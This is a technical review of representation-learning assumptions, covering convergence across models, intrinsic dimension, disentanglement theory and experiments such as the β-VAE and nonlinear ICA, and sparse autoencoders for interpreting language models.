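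If tasks share factors, networks that train on different tasks should develop similar representations. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a strong version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which increasingly capable networks converge on the same representation of the world, even if one learns from images and another from text. To test it, researchers give photographs to an image network and the matching captions to a language model. One measure, mutual nearest neighbours, finds the ten photographs closest to a given one in the image network and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model, then counts how many of those captions belong to those photographs. Another, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of examples in one network with those in the other.

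Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can look more alike by chance. For CKA, the chance level rises with the ratio of a network's width to the number of examples. Width doesn't affect the chance level for nearest neighbours, and with 1,024 pairs, unrelated representations share about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours. Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers usually report the best match over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600.

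Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling the captions, so that they no longer matched the photographs, and computing the best score each time. They set the raw score to zero if it was no higher than a threshold that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, and otherwise rescaled it. With a threshold of 0.25, for example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

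They applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. It reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable networks are therefore more similar in which things they represent as alike, but there is little evidence that their overall patterns of distances are more similar.

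In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) showed that this agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They connected all n examples in each representation using the n − 1 links with the smallest total length, which join distant groups as well as close neighbours. The share of links that two networks had in common generally rose with capability, even after the correction for chance.

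The trend weakened when You and colleagues also required the lengths of the shared links to agree. They multiplied each shared link by exp(−|log a − log b|/τ), where a and b are its rescaled lengths in the two networks. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 at τ = 1 but only 0.00007 at τ = 0.01, which they call moderate. The stricter versions of the test therefore require almost identical lengths, so networks whose lengths roughly agree can still fail.

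Agreement between representations is also only indirect evidence of shared factors. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to answer two yes/no questions about its input, one easy (linear) and one hard (highly non-linear). It answered both perfectly on new inputs, but in its last hidden layer the easy answer explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. By a standard similarity measure, this network was very similar to networks that had learned only the easy question and very different from those that had learned only the hard one. Even networks that had all learned the same hard question were not particularly similar to each other. High similarity between an image network and a language model may therefore reflect only the simplest factors they share, and low similarity does not show that they use different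 factors. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers have not agreed on what the representations are converging towards.

### Manifolds: how many dimensions do data have?

An auto-encoder builds in the manifold assumption. It is a network that turns its input into a representation and then reconstructs the input from that representation. If the representation has fewer numbers than the input, the network can keep only the most important directions of variation. Principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, does the same, but only with flat surfaces.

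A denoising auto-encoder receives an input with added noise and has to reconstruct the clean version. Suppose all the data lie evenly along a horizontal line in a plane, and the noise moves points both vertically and horizontally. The best reconstruction puts a point back on the line but cannot undo the horizontal movement, because every position on the line is equally plausible. The representation therefore has to contain the horizontal position and can ignore the vertical one. Bengio explains that regularized auto-encoders mostly capture the directions along the manifold, which in this example is the line.

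This example also gives a way to measure dimension. If the noise has variance t in each direction, the best denoiser removes the vertical part and leaves an error of t. Dividing that error by t gives 1, the dimension of the line. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) applies this measure to ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 grey pixels, so the highest possible dimension was 4,096.

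Guth and colleagues found that, over a wide range of noise levels, the dimension around different photographs varied from low values to almost 4,096. It was low for small objects on blank backgrounds and high for dense textures. The measurements at very low noise are less reliable, because pixel values come in steps of 1/256. They conclude that the dimensions are still too high to explain how networks avoid the curse of dimensionality, so images must have some further regularity.

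Other estimates for ImageNet are much lower. *MGPO* (2026) cites a range of 26 to 43 from work by Pope and colleagues in 2021. Such estimates use distances between neighbouring examples. On a surface of dimension d, the chance that the second-nearest neighbour is at least twice as far away as the nearest is 2^(−d), which is 1/4 for d = 2 and 1/1,024 for d = 10. If the two distances are almost always nearly equal, the dimension must be high. Even the closest photographs in a dataset are usually quite different, so this approach describes the coarse shape of the data, while small amounts of noise reveal the fine detail, which probably explains part of the disagreement.

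The methods also disagree on simple data. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight of them to 698 pictures of a sculpted face that differ only in camera position (two factors) and lighting (one factor). The estimates ranged from 3.5 to 25.7. For handwritten 1s, which researchers believe have between 8 and 11 dimensions, they ranged from 7.9 to 84.7. The same method gave the highest estimate both times, and without it the ranges shrink to 3.5–10.1 and 7.9–15.4.

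A language model first looks up each token in a table with one row of numbers per token. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, treated each row as a point and tested whether the points lie on a smooth surface. On such a surface, the number of points within a distance r of a given token grows roughly as r^d, so a graph of the logarithm of that number against the logarithm of r has a slope of about d. In all four language models they tested, the slope changed abruptly for some tokens, which would not happen on a smooth, gently curved surface. The estimated dimension d also varied widely from token to token.

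Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, traced most of this variation to a cluster of rows with very small numbers. If ordinary rows have length 1, two of them are about 1.41 apart, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. A row of almost zero length is only about 1 away from all of them. The two nearest neighbours of an ordinary token are therefore both short rows at nearly the same distance, which makes the dimension look very high.

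Quemy removed the shortest tenth of the rows. In GPT-2, the median dimension by Robinson and colleagues' own test then fell from 507 to 41. In the Pythia models, earlier work had reported that the dimension grew with model size, from 27 to 122. Without the short rows it was about 10 to 17 at every size, whereas removing a random tenth slightly raised the estimates. The formal result still held, but narrowly, as the test rejected a smooth surface at 3 of 4,000 GPT-2 tokens before the removal and at 2 afterwards. These few tokens refute the claim that the whole table is a smooth surface. A learner needs only the weaker claim that most data lie near a surface of low dimension. The new measurements fit that claim well, since they are far below the 5,120 numbers in each row of the largest Pythia model.

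The table is also only the first step in the model's computation. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the representations in later layers, which depend on the surrounding text, do lie near a low-dimensional surface.

### Clustering: separate islands or one connected region?

The clustering assumption adds to the manifold assumption that each category has its own manifold. Self-training works because of this assumption. In the earlier example, the learner used the gap between 0.6 and 0.8 to decide where to stop. Consistency regularization builds the assumption in by requiring that small changes to an input leave its category the same, which pushes boundaries into regions with few examples.

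Simple image datasets provide good evidence for it. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Brown and colleagues in which images of the same class seemed to form one connected region, and different classes seemed to form separate regions with different dimensions.

Guth and colleagues tested the idea on a much more varied collection by training a network to estimate the probability density of ImageNet photographs. Reducing a photograph's contrast raised its density, and changing its brightness had little effect. Fading one photograph to uniform grey and then gradually bringing up another therefore passes through no improbable images, so the photographs do not form clusters separated by regions of low density.

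This contradicts the strict version of the assumption, but not the version in the 2013 list, which concerns the straight line between two examples of different classes. The route through grey is not a straight line, because it bends in the middle. A faded cat remains a cat until almost all the contrast has gone, so the categories may meet only around the blank image. Nearly blank images are also rare despite their high density, because they occupy a tiny volume.

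Clusters may also correspond to something other than the labels. In the low-light photographs of *3L-D* (2026), different recorded sequences occupy distinct regions, which reflect the variety of scenes. Under the assumption of multiple factors, this should be common. If ten independent yes/no factors describe faces, the data form up to 1,024 clusters, and a category such as "wears glasses" contains up to 512 of them. A learner given only the clusters needs a label for each one, whereas a learner given the factors has to choose among only 20 rules (ten factors, each with two ways to assign yes and no), so as few as five labelled examples could be enough.

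### Linear dependencies in language models

Few important relationships in raw data are linear, but a good representation can make them linear. For example, the law that force equals mass times acceleration becomes a sum if the representation contains the logarithms of the three quantities. Neural networks build in this assumption by ending with a weighted sum, so the hidden layers have to make the problem linear.

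Many researchers now make a related claim about language models, that a network represents each feature as a direction. This is called the linear representation hypothesis. An early example came from word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. The vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" is close to the one for "queen". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that how often such analogies work depends heavily on the test. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one collection and less than 30% in a larger one.

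The choice of feature matters just as much. Researchers trained a network on records of the board game Othello, then tried to read the state of the board from its hidden layers with linear classifiers. The classifiers were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at telling the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's. The two descriptions contain the same information if one knows whose turn it is. But a piece's colour depends on the turn and the owner as parity depends on two bits, and no linear rule can compute parity.

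Some features do not lie along a single direction. For example, several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. On a scale from 1 to 7, moving to the next day means adding 1, except after Sunday, when it means subtracting 6. On a circle with seven evenly spaced points, it always means turning by about 51 degrees, which is a linear operation on the two coordinates. The circle contradicts the hypothesis that every feature is one direction, but it supports the 2013 assumption that good representations make the relationships between factors simple.

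Models learn other relationships without representing them linearly. In two language models, researchers looked for a linear map from the representation of a subject to that of a related object. They found one for countries and their capitals but not for companies and their chief executives. Whether they found a map was correlated with how often the two names occurred together in the training data. Linear structure may therefore partly reflect how often a model has seen a fact, although Lee and colleagues note that nobody has established whether frequency is the cause.

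Lee and colleagues argue that the general hypothesis, as usually stated, is not testable. The claim that all features are linear is false, and no counterexample can refute the claim that some are. They propose testing one case at a time, by fixing the model, layer, feature and set of inputs, and asking whether any linear map predicts the feature with an error below a chosen tolerance. This test does not show whether the model uses that linear representation. Researchers can find that out only by changing the representation and checking that the output changes accordingly. The theorems that explain linear structure apply to the last layer, but experiments find it most clearly in the middle layers.

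Linearity, sparsity and manifolds fit into one geometric picture. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) considers representations that add up a few feature directions, each multiplied by a positive number. With ten features and two active at a time, the possible representations form 45 flat wedges that meet at zero, one for each pair of features. Each wedge is two-dimensional however many features the model has, so measuring the dimension around one point gives the number of active features, not the total. If some features are curves, such as the circle of weekdays, the wedges become sums of curved and straight pieces. The dimension should rise wherever more features are active, and Guth and colleagues found something similar in photographs. The images with the lowest local dimension were also the most probable, and they tended to be sparse, with most of their detail in a few wavelet coefficients.

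## Disentanglement: can separate factors be found without labels?

The assumption of multiple factors in the 2013 list led researchers to hope that a model could find the factors in unlabelled data and give each its own coordinate, so that later tasks would need few labels. They call this a disentangled representation. For pictures of apples that differ in size and colour, one coordinate would change only with size and another only with colour.

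### The β-VAE

The best-known attempt came from Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*. They started from the variational auto-encoder (VAE), an auto-encoder that adds noise to its representation. For each image x, an encoder network outputs a mean μ and a width σ for every coordinate. The model draws a random value for each coordinate from the Gaussian distribution with that mean and width, and a decoder network reconstructs the image from the list of values, z. Training maximizes

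E[log p(x|z)] − β·KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

In the reconstruction term, p(x|z) is the probability the decoder assigns to the original image, and E is the average over random draws of z. The term is high when the decoder can recover the image.

The other term is a penalty. Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for the image, and p(z) is a fixed prior distribution in which all coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and width 1. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. For one coordinate it equals

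½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

This penalty is zero if the coordinate has mean 0 and width 1 for every image, but then the coordinate contains no information. For a coordinate with mean 1, the penalty is 0.8 if the width is 0.5 and 2.3 if the width is 0.1, so more precise values are penalized more. The penalty is multiplied by β, which is 1 in an ordinary VAE. With β = 1, narrowing the width from 0.5 to 0.1 improves the objective if it raises the log-probability of the image by more than 1.5. With β = 5, the increase has to be more than about 7.5.

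Averaged over all images, the penalty is the sum of two quantities. The first is the amount of information the representation contains about the image. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) attributes the separation of factors to the limit on this information. If a network can transmit only a little, it does best to start with the factor that most improves the reconstruction. The second is the distance between the overall distribution of representations and the prior. Penalizing this distance pushes the coordinates to be statistically independent. Higgins and colleagues reasoned that if some of the factors in the data are also independent, the most efficient representation should give each its own coordinate.

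In a β-VAE trained on photographs of celebrities with β = 250, one coordinate turned the head and another changed the hairstyle. In an ordinary VAE, the coordinate that turned the head also changed the person's emotion, glasses and gender. On pictures of chairs, the β-VAE learned width and leg style without labels for either. The strong penalty blurred fine details. Because the training objective does not measure disentanglement, Higgins and colleagues had to choose β by looking at the pictures or by using some labelled factors.

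### Rotating two Gaussian factors

Suppose that all images show one object that varies only in size, s, and brightness, b. Both are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and width 1, measured from the average. Now define two other numbers by rotating the axes by 45 degrees:

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (b − s)/√2.

| Image | s | b | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: average object | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: larger | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
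| C: brighter | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| D: larger and brighter | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The probability density of two such Gaussians depends only on s² + b², which equals u² + v², so u and v are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and width 1. A decoder that receives u and v can rotate them back to s and b and then draw the object, producing the same images with the same probabilities. However many unlabelled images a learner sees, they fit both descriptions equally well. A representation that separates size from brightness mixes u with v, and vice versa. The same holds for every other angle.

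Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this problem extends beyond Gaussians. For two or more independent factors with any continuous distributions, infinitely many transformations mix all the factors but leave their joint distribution unchanged. For example, if both factors are uniform between 0 and 1, we can replace each value with the Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotate the pair, and convert back. One such rotation turns (0.90, 0.50) into (0.82, 0.18), and the transformed factors are still independent and uniform. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen had published a similar result in 1999.

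An older method, independent component analysis (ICA), avoids the problem with the strong assumption that the data are a linear function of the factors and at most one factor is Gaussian. For example, two independent uniform factors fill a square evenly. Rotating the square gives a diamond, in which an extreme value on one axis forces the other value to be near the middle, so the rotated coordinates are not independent and ICA can reject them. A learner with a neural network as decoder cannot reject wrong coordinates this way, because the network can undo non-linear transformations like the one above.

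The theorem concerns arbitrary ways of generating images, much as the no-free-lunch theorem concerns arbitrary rules. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a method needs an inductive bias to prefer one description, and that this bias must suit the data. The β-VAE may have succeeded on faces and chairs because it has a suitable bias, or because Higgins and colleagues were lucky with some of their training runs.

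### An experiment with 12,000 models

To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of VAE, each with a different penalty, on seven datasets of simple images with known factors, such as shape, size and position. They used six strengths for each penalty and trained every combination with 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. They scored each model with six published measures of disentanglement.

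The random seed mattered about as much as the method. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the other 41%. Because of the seed, a model trained with a poor penalty strength often scored higher than one trained with a good penalty strength.

Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to recognize the good runs without labels. Neither the reconstruction error nor the other label-free scores they tried were consistently related to disentanglement. They also tried choosing the method and penalty strength that did best on one dataset and using them on another. This did at least as well as a random choice in 59% of trials, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

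The journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), extended the study to more than 14,000 models, an eighth dataset and a seventh measure. It also shows that two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. The mutual information gap, which is low if several coordinates contain the same factor, was 0.66 for one model and 0.33 for another that looks about equally disentangled. DCI disentanglement, which is low if one coordinate contains several factors, was 0.77 for the first model and 0.94 for the second.

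Locatello and colleagues also tested whether disentanglement reduces the number of labels that a later task needs. They trained logistic regression (a linear classifier) and boosted trees to predict the factors from each model's representation, then divided the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have a higher ratio. The clearest exception was one dataset of coloured 3D shapes, where higher scores on two of the measures were associated with better results for boosted trees. As with the rotated tables, trees benefit if each coordinate has its own meaning, whereas a linear classifier can use a factor that lies in any direction.

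This is weaker evidence against the hope than it may seem, because most of the models had not separated the factors well and the later task was very simple. Locatello and colleagues cite a 2019 study by van Steenkiste and others in which disentangled representations did reduce the number of examples needed for puzzles modelled on Raven's matrices, where the solver must work out how the panels in a grid are related.

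### Pairs of images

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) showed in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that a learner can recover the factors with a little extra information. It trains on pairs of images that share some factors, as two nearby frames of a video do, without labels for which factors have changed.

In the table above, images A and B form such a pair, because the size changes and the brightness stays the same. In the rotated description, both u and v change. If exactly one factor is known to change in every pair, the learner can reject u and v.

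The theorem assumes that the factors are independent and continuous, that the images determine them through a smooth and reversible function, that data are unlimited, and that the number of factors that change is known. The key assumption is that, for every factor, there is a positive probability that it is the only factor shared within both of two randomly chosen pairs. Suppose there are four factors, and every pair shares either factors 1 and 2 or factors 3 and 4. Two pairs then have both factors of a group in common or none, so the learner can separate the groups but not factor 1 from factor 2. If some pairs also share factors 1 and 3, and others 2 and 4, the condition holds. The learner can then recover every factor, but not their order or the scale on which each is measured.

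The practical method does not require knowing how many factors change. For each pair, it measures how much the encoder's distributions for the two images differ on each coordinate, and sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest differences. If the differences on four coordinates are 0.1, 0.2, 3.0 and 0.1, the threshold is 1.55, and only the third coordinate counts as changed. On each of the other three, the method replaces the two images' distributions with their average, so both images share the same distribution there. The model is then trained with the β-VAE objective.

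This method clearly beat the purely unsupervised models on five datasets, including one of real photographs of a robot arm. The researchers could choose good runs without labels, using the reconstruction error on pairs. In most cases β = 1 worked best, so the pairs seem to have made the extra penalty unnecessary. More disentangled representations also tended to give higher accuracy on a harder kind of generalization, for example when a classifier learned shapes from red objects only and then had to recognize them in other colours.

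The pairs were still artificial, because the researchers made them by redrawing some of the known factors at random. In a video, when a factor changes, it usually changes only slightly, and several factors often change together.

### Time order and labels

Other results use an extra variable recorded with each example. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (2016) divides a recording into time segments and trains a network to recognize which segment a moment comes from. If the statistics of the factors change between segments in a suitable way, the network recovers a linear mixture of the factors, each distorted in some way, such as by squaring. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) extends this to any extra variable, such as the time or the recent past, by training a network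 to distinguish real pairs of data and extra variable from shuffled pairs.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) built the same idea into a VAE called iVAE. The model assumes that the factors are independent within each segment or class, and that their distributions differ enough between segments. If there are n factors and each distribution has k adjustable parameters, the theorem requires at least nk + 1 segments whose parameters do not differ in redundant ways. For five Gaussian factors whose means and variances both change, it requires at least eleven segments.

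Whether differences between segments reveal the true factors depends on what changes. If two Gaussian factors always have width 1 and only their means change, each segment is a round cloud of points with its own centre. Rotating everything gives round clouds with other centres, so the learner can't identify the true axes. But if one factor varies twice as much in some segment, that cloud is an ellipse along the true axes. Rotation tilts the ellipse, so the new coordinates are correlated and the learner can rule them out.

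Khemakhem and colleagues tested this on five artificial signals in 40 segments, mixed by a neural network. iVAE's factors had a mean correlation of over 0.95 with the true ones, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a related method failed. The data were generated to meet the theorem's assumptions, so the experiment confirms the theorem but does not show how often real data meet them.

### Restricting how factors affect the image

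Another way to exclude the rotated description is to limit the functions that can turn factors into images. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, require that a small change in one factor alters the image in a direction perpendicular to the changes caused by the other factors. Size and brightness nearly meet this condition, since enlarging an object mostly affects the pixels at its edge and brightening it mostly affects those inside. Their rotated versions, u and v, usually do not. Increasing u makes the object larger and brighter, and increasing v makes it smaller and brighter. These two changes are perpendicular only if size and brightness alter the image equally strongly.

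Simon and colleagues prove that this condition, with some technical ones, is enough to recover independent factors without labels if at most one is Gaussian. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which allows any generating function. They also cover dependent factors, such as hair length and gender, if every combination of values is possible. Their example is the position of a ball on a field, which we can describe by its distances along two sides or by its distance and direction from the centre. On a rectangular field, every combination of the two side distances occurs, but the largest distances from the centre occur only towards the corners. This requirement therefore favours the side distances. On a field shaped like half a ring, it would favour distance and direction.

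Simon and colleagues consider perpendicular effects part of what makes factors separate, but some factors that people consider separate lack them. For example, a stronger lamp and a paler surface both lighten the same pixels. The condition may still explain some of the β-VAE's successes, since earlier work found that VAE training implicitly favours perpendicular effects.

Proofs of this kind remain one of the main goals of disentanglement research. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) also derives conditions that involve only how factors act on the data, with no assumptions about their statistics. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) points out that a network could learn nearly the same representation in every training run and still mix the true factors in the same way each time. It proves that, for some kinds of model, the representations from different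 runs match up to a small error and, in most cases, a linear mixture. Applying ICA afterwards removes much of that mixture, and under further assumptions about the data it also recovers the true factors.

### Factors in large models

Research on large models no longer requires each factor to have its own coordinate, because a model can represent a factor as a direction or a small subspace. Most attempts to find unlabelled factors inside language models now rely on the sparsity assumption, using the sparse autoencoders described in the next section.

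*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained transformers on sequences generated by several independent hidden factors. A model could track the probability of every combination of factor values or track each factor separately. With five factors of three values each, tracking the combinations would take 3^5 − 1 = 242 numbers, while tracking the factors separately would take only 5 × 2 = 10. The transformers learned to track them separately, with each factor in its own subspace of about two dimensions, nearly perpendicular to the others, even in models with far more room than they needed. Training used no factor labels, but the researchers had built the factors into the data and knew what to look for.

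Evidence of the same structure is weaker in models trained on real images. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, examined CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. If a representation is a sum of one part per concept, the representations of a red car and a blue car differ in the same way as those of a red bus and a blue bus. A classifier can then handle red buses without having seen any. In all three models, the representations were partly sums of this kind, with nearly perpendicular parts for different concepts. The closer the representations came to this structure, the better the models recognized combinations that were not in the training data. Uselis and colleagues also prove that, under standard training, reliable generalization of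 this kind requires such a structure.

The training task seems to matter a great deal. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) measured how well models of atoms and molecules separate geometry from chemical composition. A training task that suited this separation helped more than an architecture with built-in rotational symmetry. Both factors were known in advance, so this is an easier problem than the one the β-VAE was meant to solve.

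Ordinary training may not separate factors. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that gradient descent tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations, in which a network stores one regularity in several unconnected pieces and mixes unrelated regularities together. The paper mainly compares small networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, and others learned to draw the same pictures by gradient descent. The outputs were nearly identical, but the Picbreeder networks had much more orderly representations. Learning to draw one picture puts little pressure on a network to separate factors, so it is uncertain how far this result applies to large models trained on varied data.

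*Are UFOs Real?* (November 2026) adds an auto-encoder during training to try to correct the problem. The auto-encoder's loss rewards regular activation patterns like those in the Picbreeder networks, so the preference for separate factors comes from the loss rather than the data.

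## Sparse codes and slowly changing features

The β-VAE turns the assumption of independent factors into a penalty that training minimizes. Two other assumptions on the 2013 list, sparsity (few causes matter for any one observation) and temporal coherence (important causes usually change slowly), can also be written as training objectives.

### A penalty on active features

Sparse coding describes an input x, such as a small piece of a photograph, as a weighted sum of patterns φ₁, φ₂ and so on. The learner has to find both the patterns, which stay the same for all inputs, and the weights a₁, a₂ and so on, which differ from input to input. It minimizes

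‖x − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ·Σ |aᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the weights, and λ determines how much it counts.

Suppose x consists of two pixels that both have the value 1, and the patterns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The first two patterns reproduce x with weights of 1 each, which sum to 2. The third reproduces it alone with a weight of 1.41, so the penalty is lower for the single pattern. A penalty on the squared weights would instead be lowest when all three patterns are used, with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71, because their squares add up to 1 instead of 2. The sparse penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly too faint. With λ = 0.2, for example, the best weight for the third pattern is 1.31 instead of 1.41.

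The learner alternates between two steps. It first holds the patterns fixed and finds the best weights for each of a batch of inputs. Then it holds the weights fixed and moves each pattern φᵢ a little in the direction

aᵢ·(x − Σ aⱼφⱼ),

averaged over the batch. The difference in brackets is the part of the input that the sum has missed. Patterns with large weights absorb most of it, and patterns with zero weight do not change. The learner also has to control the length of the patterns. Otherwise, it could double every pattern and halve every weight, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged and halve the penalty, and repeat this without end.

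### Edges from natural photographs

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field applied this procedure to 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten unlabeled photographs of nature in the American northwest. Their 192 patterns started out random and settled after about 400,000 patches.

Nearly all the learned patterns were short edges or bars, each with its own position, angle and scale. Cells in the first visual area of a mammal's brain respond best to patterns much like these. Principal components analysis instead finds patterns that stretch across the whole piece. It uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, so it gives the same result for artificial images that have the same correlations but no edges.

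Sparse weights alone would have been weak evidence for the assumption, because the penalty makes any code sparse. Olshausen and Field measured sparsity with kurtosis, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are large. Kurtosis was already 7 with the random starting patterns and rose to 20 with the learned ones. The reconstruction error was 10% of the variance of the images. When tested on artificial images made from a few known patterns at a time, the method recovered those patterns.

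### Sparse autoencoders

Since 2023, many researchers have used the same assumption to interpret language models. A single unit in these models often responds to several unrelated topics. One explanation, called superposition, is that the model stores more feature directions than it has units, and only a few of them are active at a time. The activity h of a layer would then be a sparse sum of feature directions, much as a photograph is a sparse sum of edges.

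A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions. It computes

z = ReLU(W·h + b) and ĥ = D·z + c,

where z contains one number per feature and the columns of D are the feature directions. Training minimizes the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus λ times the sum of the numbers in z. Sparse coding searches for the best weights separately for every input, but the autoencoder computes them in a single step, which makes it practical for billions of tokens. A popular version, TopK, has no penalty. It keeps the k largest numbers in z and sets the others to zero, which avoids the faint reconstructions.

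The autoencoders are very wide. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) studied a layer with 2,304 numbers per token, using an autoencoder with 73,728 features, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time. In 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4.

Many of the features are easy to describe. Early work on small transformers found features for DNA sequences and for legal language. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) studied two embedding models, language models that turn a text into a list of numbers. Its largest autoencoder had 114,762 pairs of features in which one is a special case of the other. One chain of these pairs goes from music to jazz to John Coltrane.

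### Do different runs find the same features?

If a model has a fixed set of features, two autoencoders trained on the same data should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random starting weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other and counted the pair as shared if the directions were within about 45 degrees. In autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared. Many of the others were also easy to interpret, so each run had missed meaningful features.

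A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs well without learning the same features as one trained on more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the reconstruction was nearly as good, but only 2% of the features closely matched those from the 500-million-token run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

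The unstable features matter less than the stable ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the small model GPT-2 and measured how often each feature recurred across runs. Most recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Together they covered a space that recurred across runs, even though the individual features did not.

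Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, offer an explanation. A sparse autoencoder assumes that each concept is one direction, but colours, temperatures and weekdays lie along curves and surfaces. If a concept occupies a circle, three directions 120 degrees apart can reproduce every point on it, with at most two active at a time. Turning all three by 60 degrees works just as well, but each new direction is then 60 degrees from the nearest old one, so the two sets count as having no directions in common. This is the same ambiguity as with the rotated Gaussian factors in the previous section. It is not evidence against sparsity, since it may still be true that only a few concepts are active at once.

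### Features that split

When researchers make an autoencoder larger, a general feature often splits into specific ones. Peng and colleagues tracked a feature for words that begin with "a". In an autoencoder with 512 features, it responded to nearly all such words. In one with 2,048, it responded to only 24% of those beginning with "ab" and 39% of those beginning with "as", because separate features for these pairs of letters responded instead.

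The limit on active features can cause this splitting. Using both a general and a specific feature to describe a word that begins with "ab" takes two of the allowed active features, while a merged feature takes one. Consistent with this, the general feature recovered in the largest autoencoders, which could have more features active. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller autoencoders the same number, the splitting disappeared.

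They also proved that, if the activity is a sparse sum of a fixed set of features and the limit is suitable, larger autoencoders should keep the most common features and add rarer ones. About 70% of the directions in their autoencoders with 4,096 features had a counterpart in every larger one, up to 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with a median of 1% for principal components analysis. These results support the assumption better than the comparison of random seeds did, but they cover only embedding models, and the theorem's guarantee covers only the most common features.

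### Tests against simple baselines

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders work when the data are known to be sparse. They generated artificial activity from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, but three other kinds of autoencoder found almost none. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK found 43% and the other three found only 7% to 9%, although all four explained 71% of the variance. Almost all the directions they found were common ones. Because the data were sparse by construction, these failures must come from the method.

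The researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models while preventing parts of each autoencoder from learning. In one version, the feature directions stayed close to their random starting values. The restricted versions scored nearly as well as normal ones on how easily a language model could describe their features (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well single features predicted known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). A sparse code can look meaningful before it has learned much, as with the kurtosis of Olshausen and Field's random patterns. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found a model's own features.

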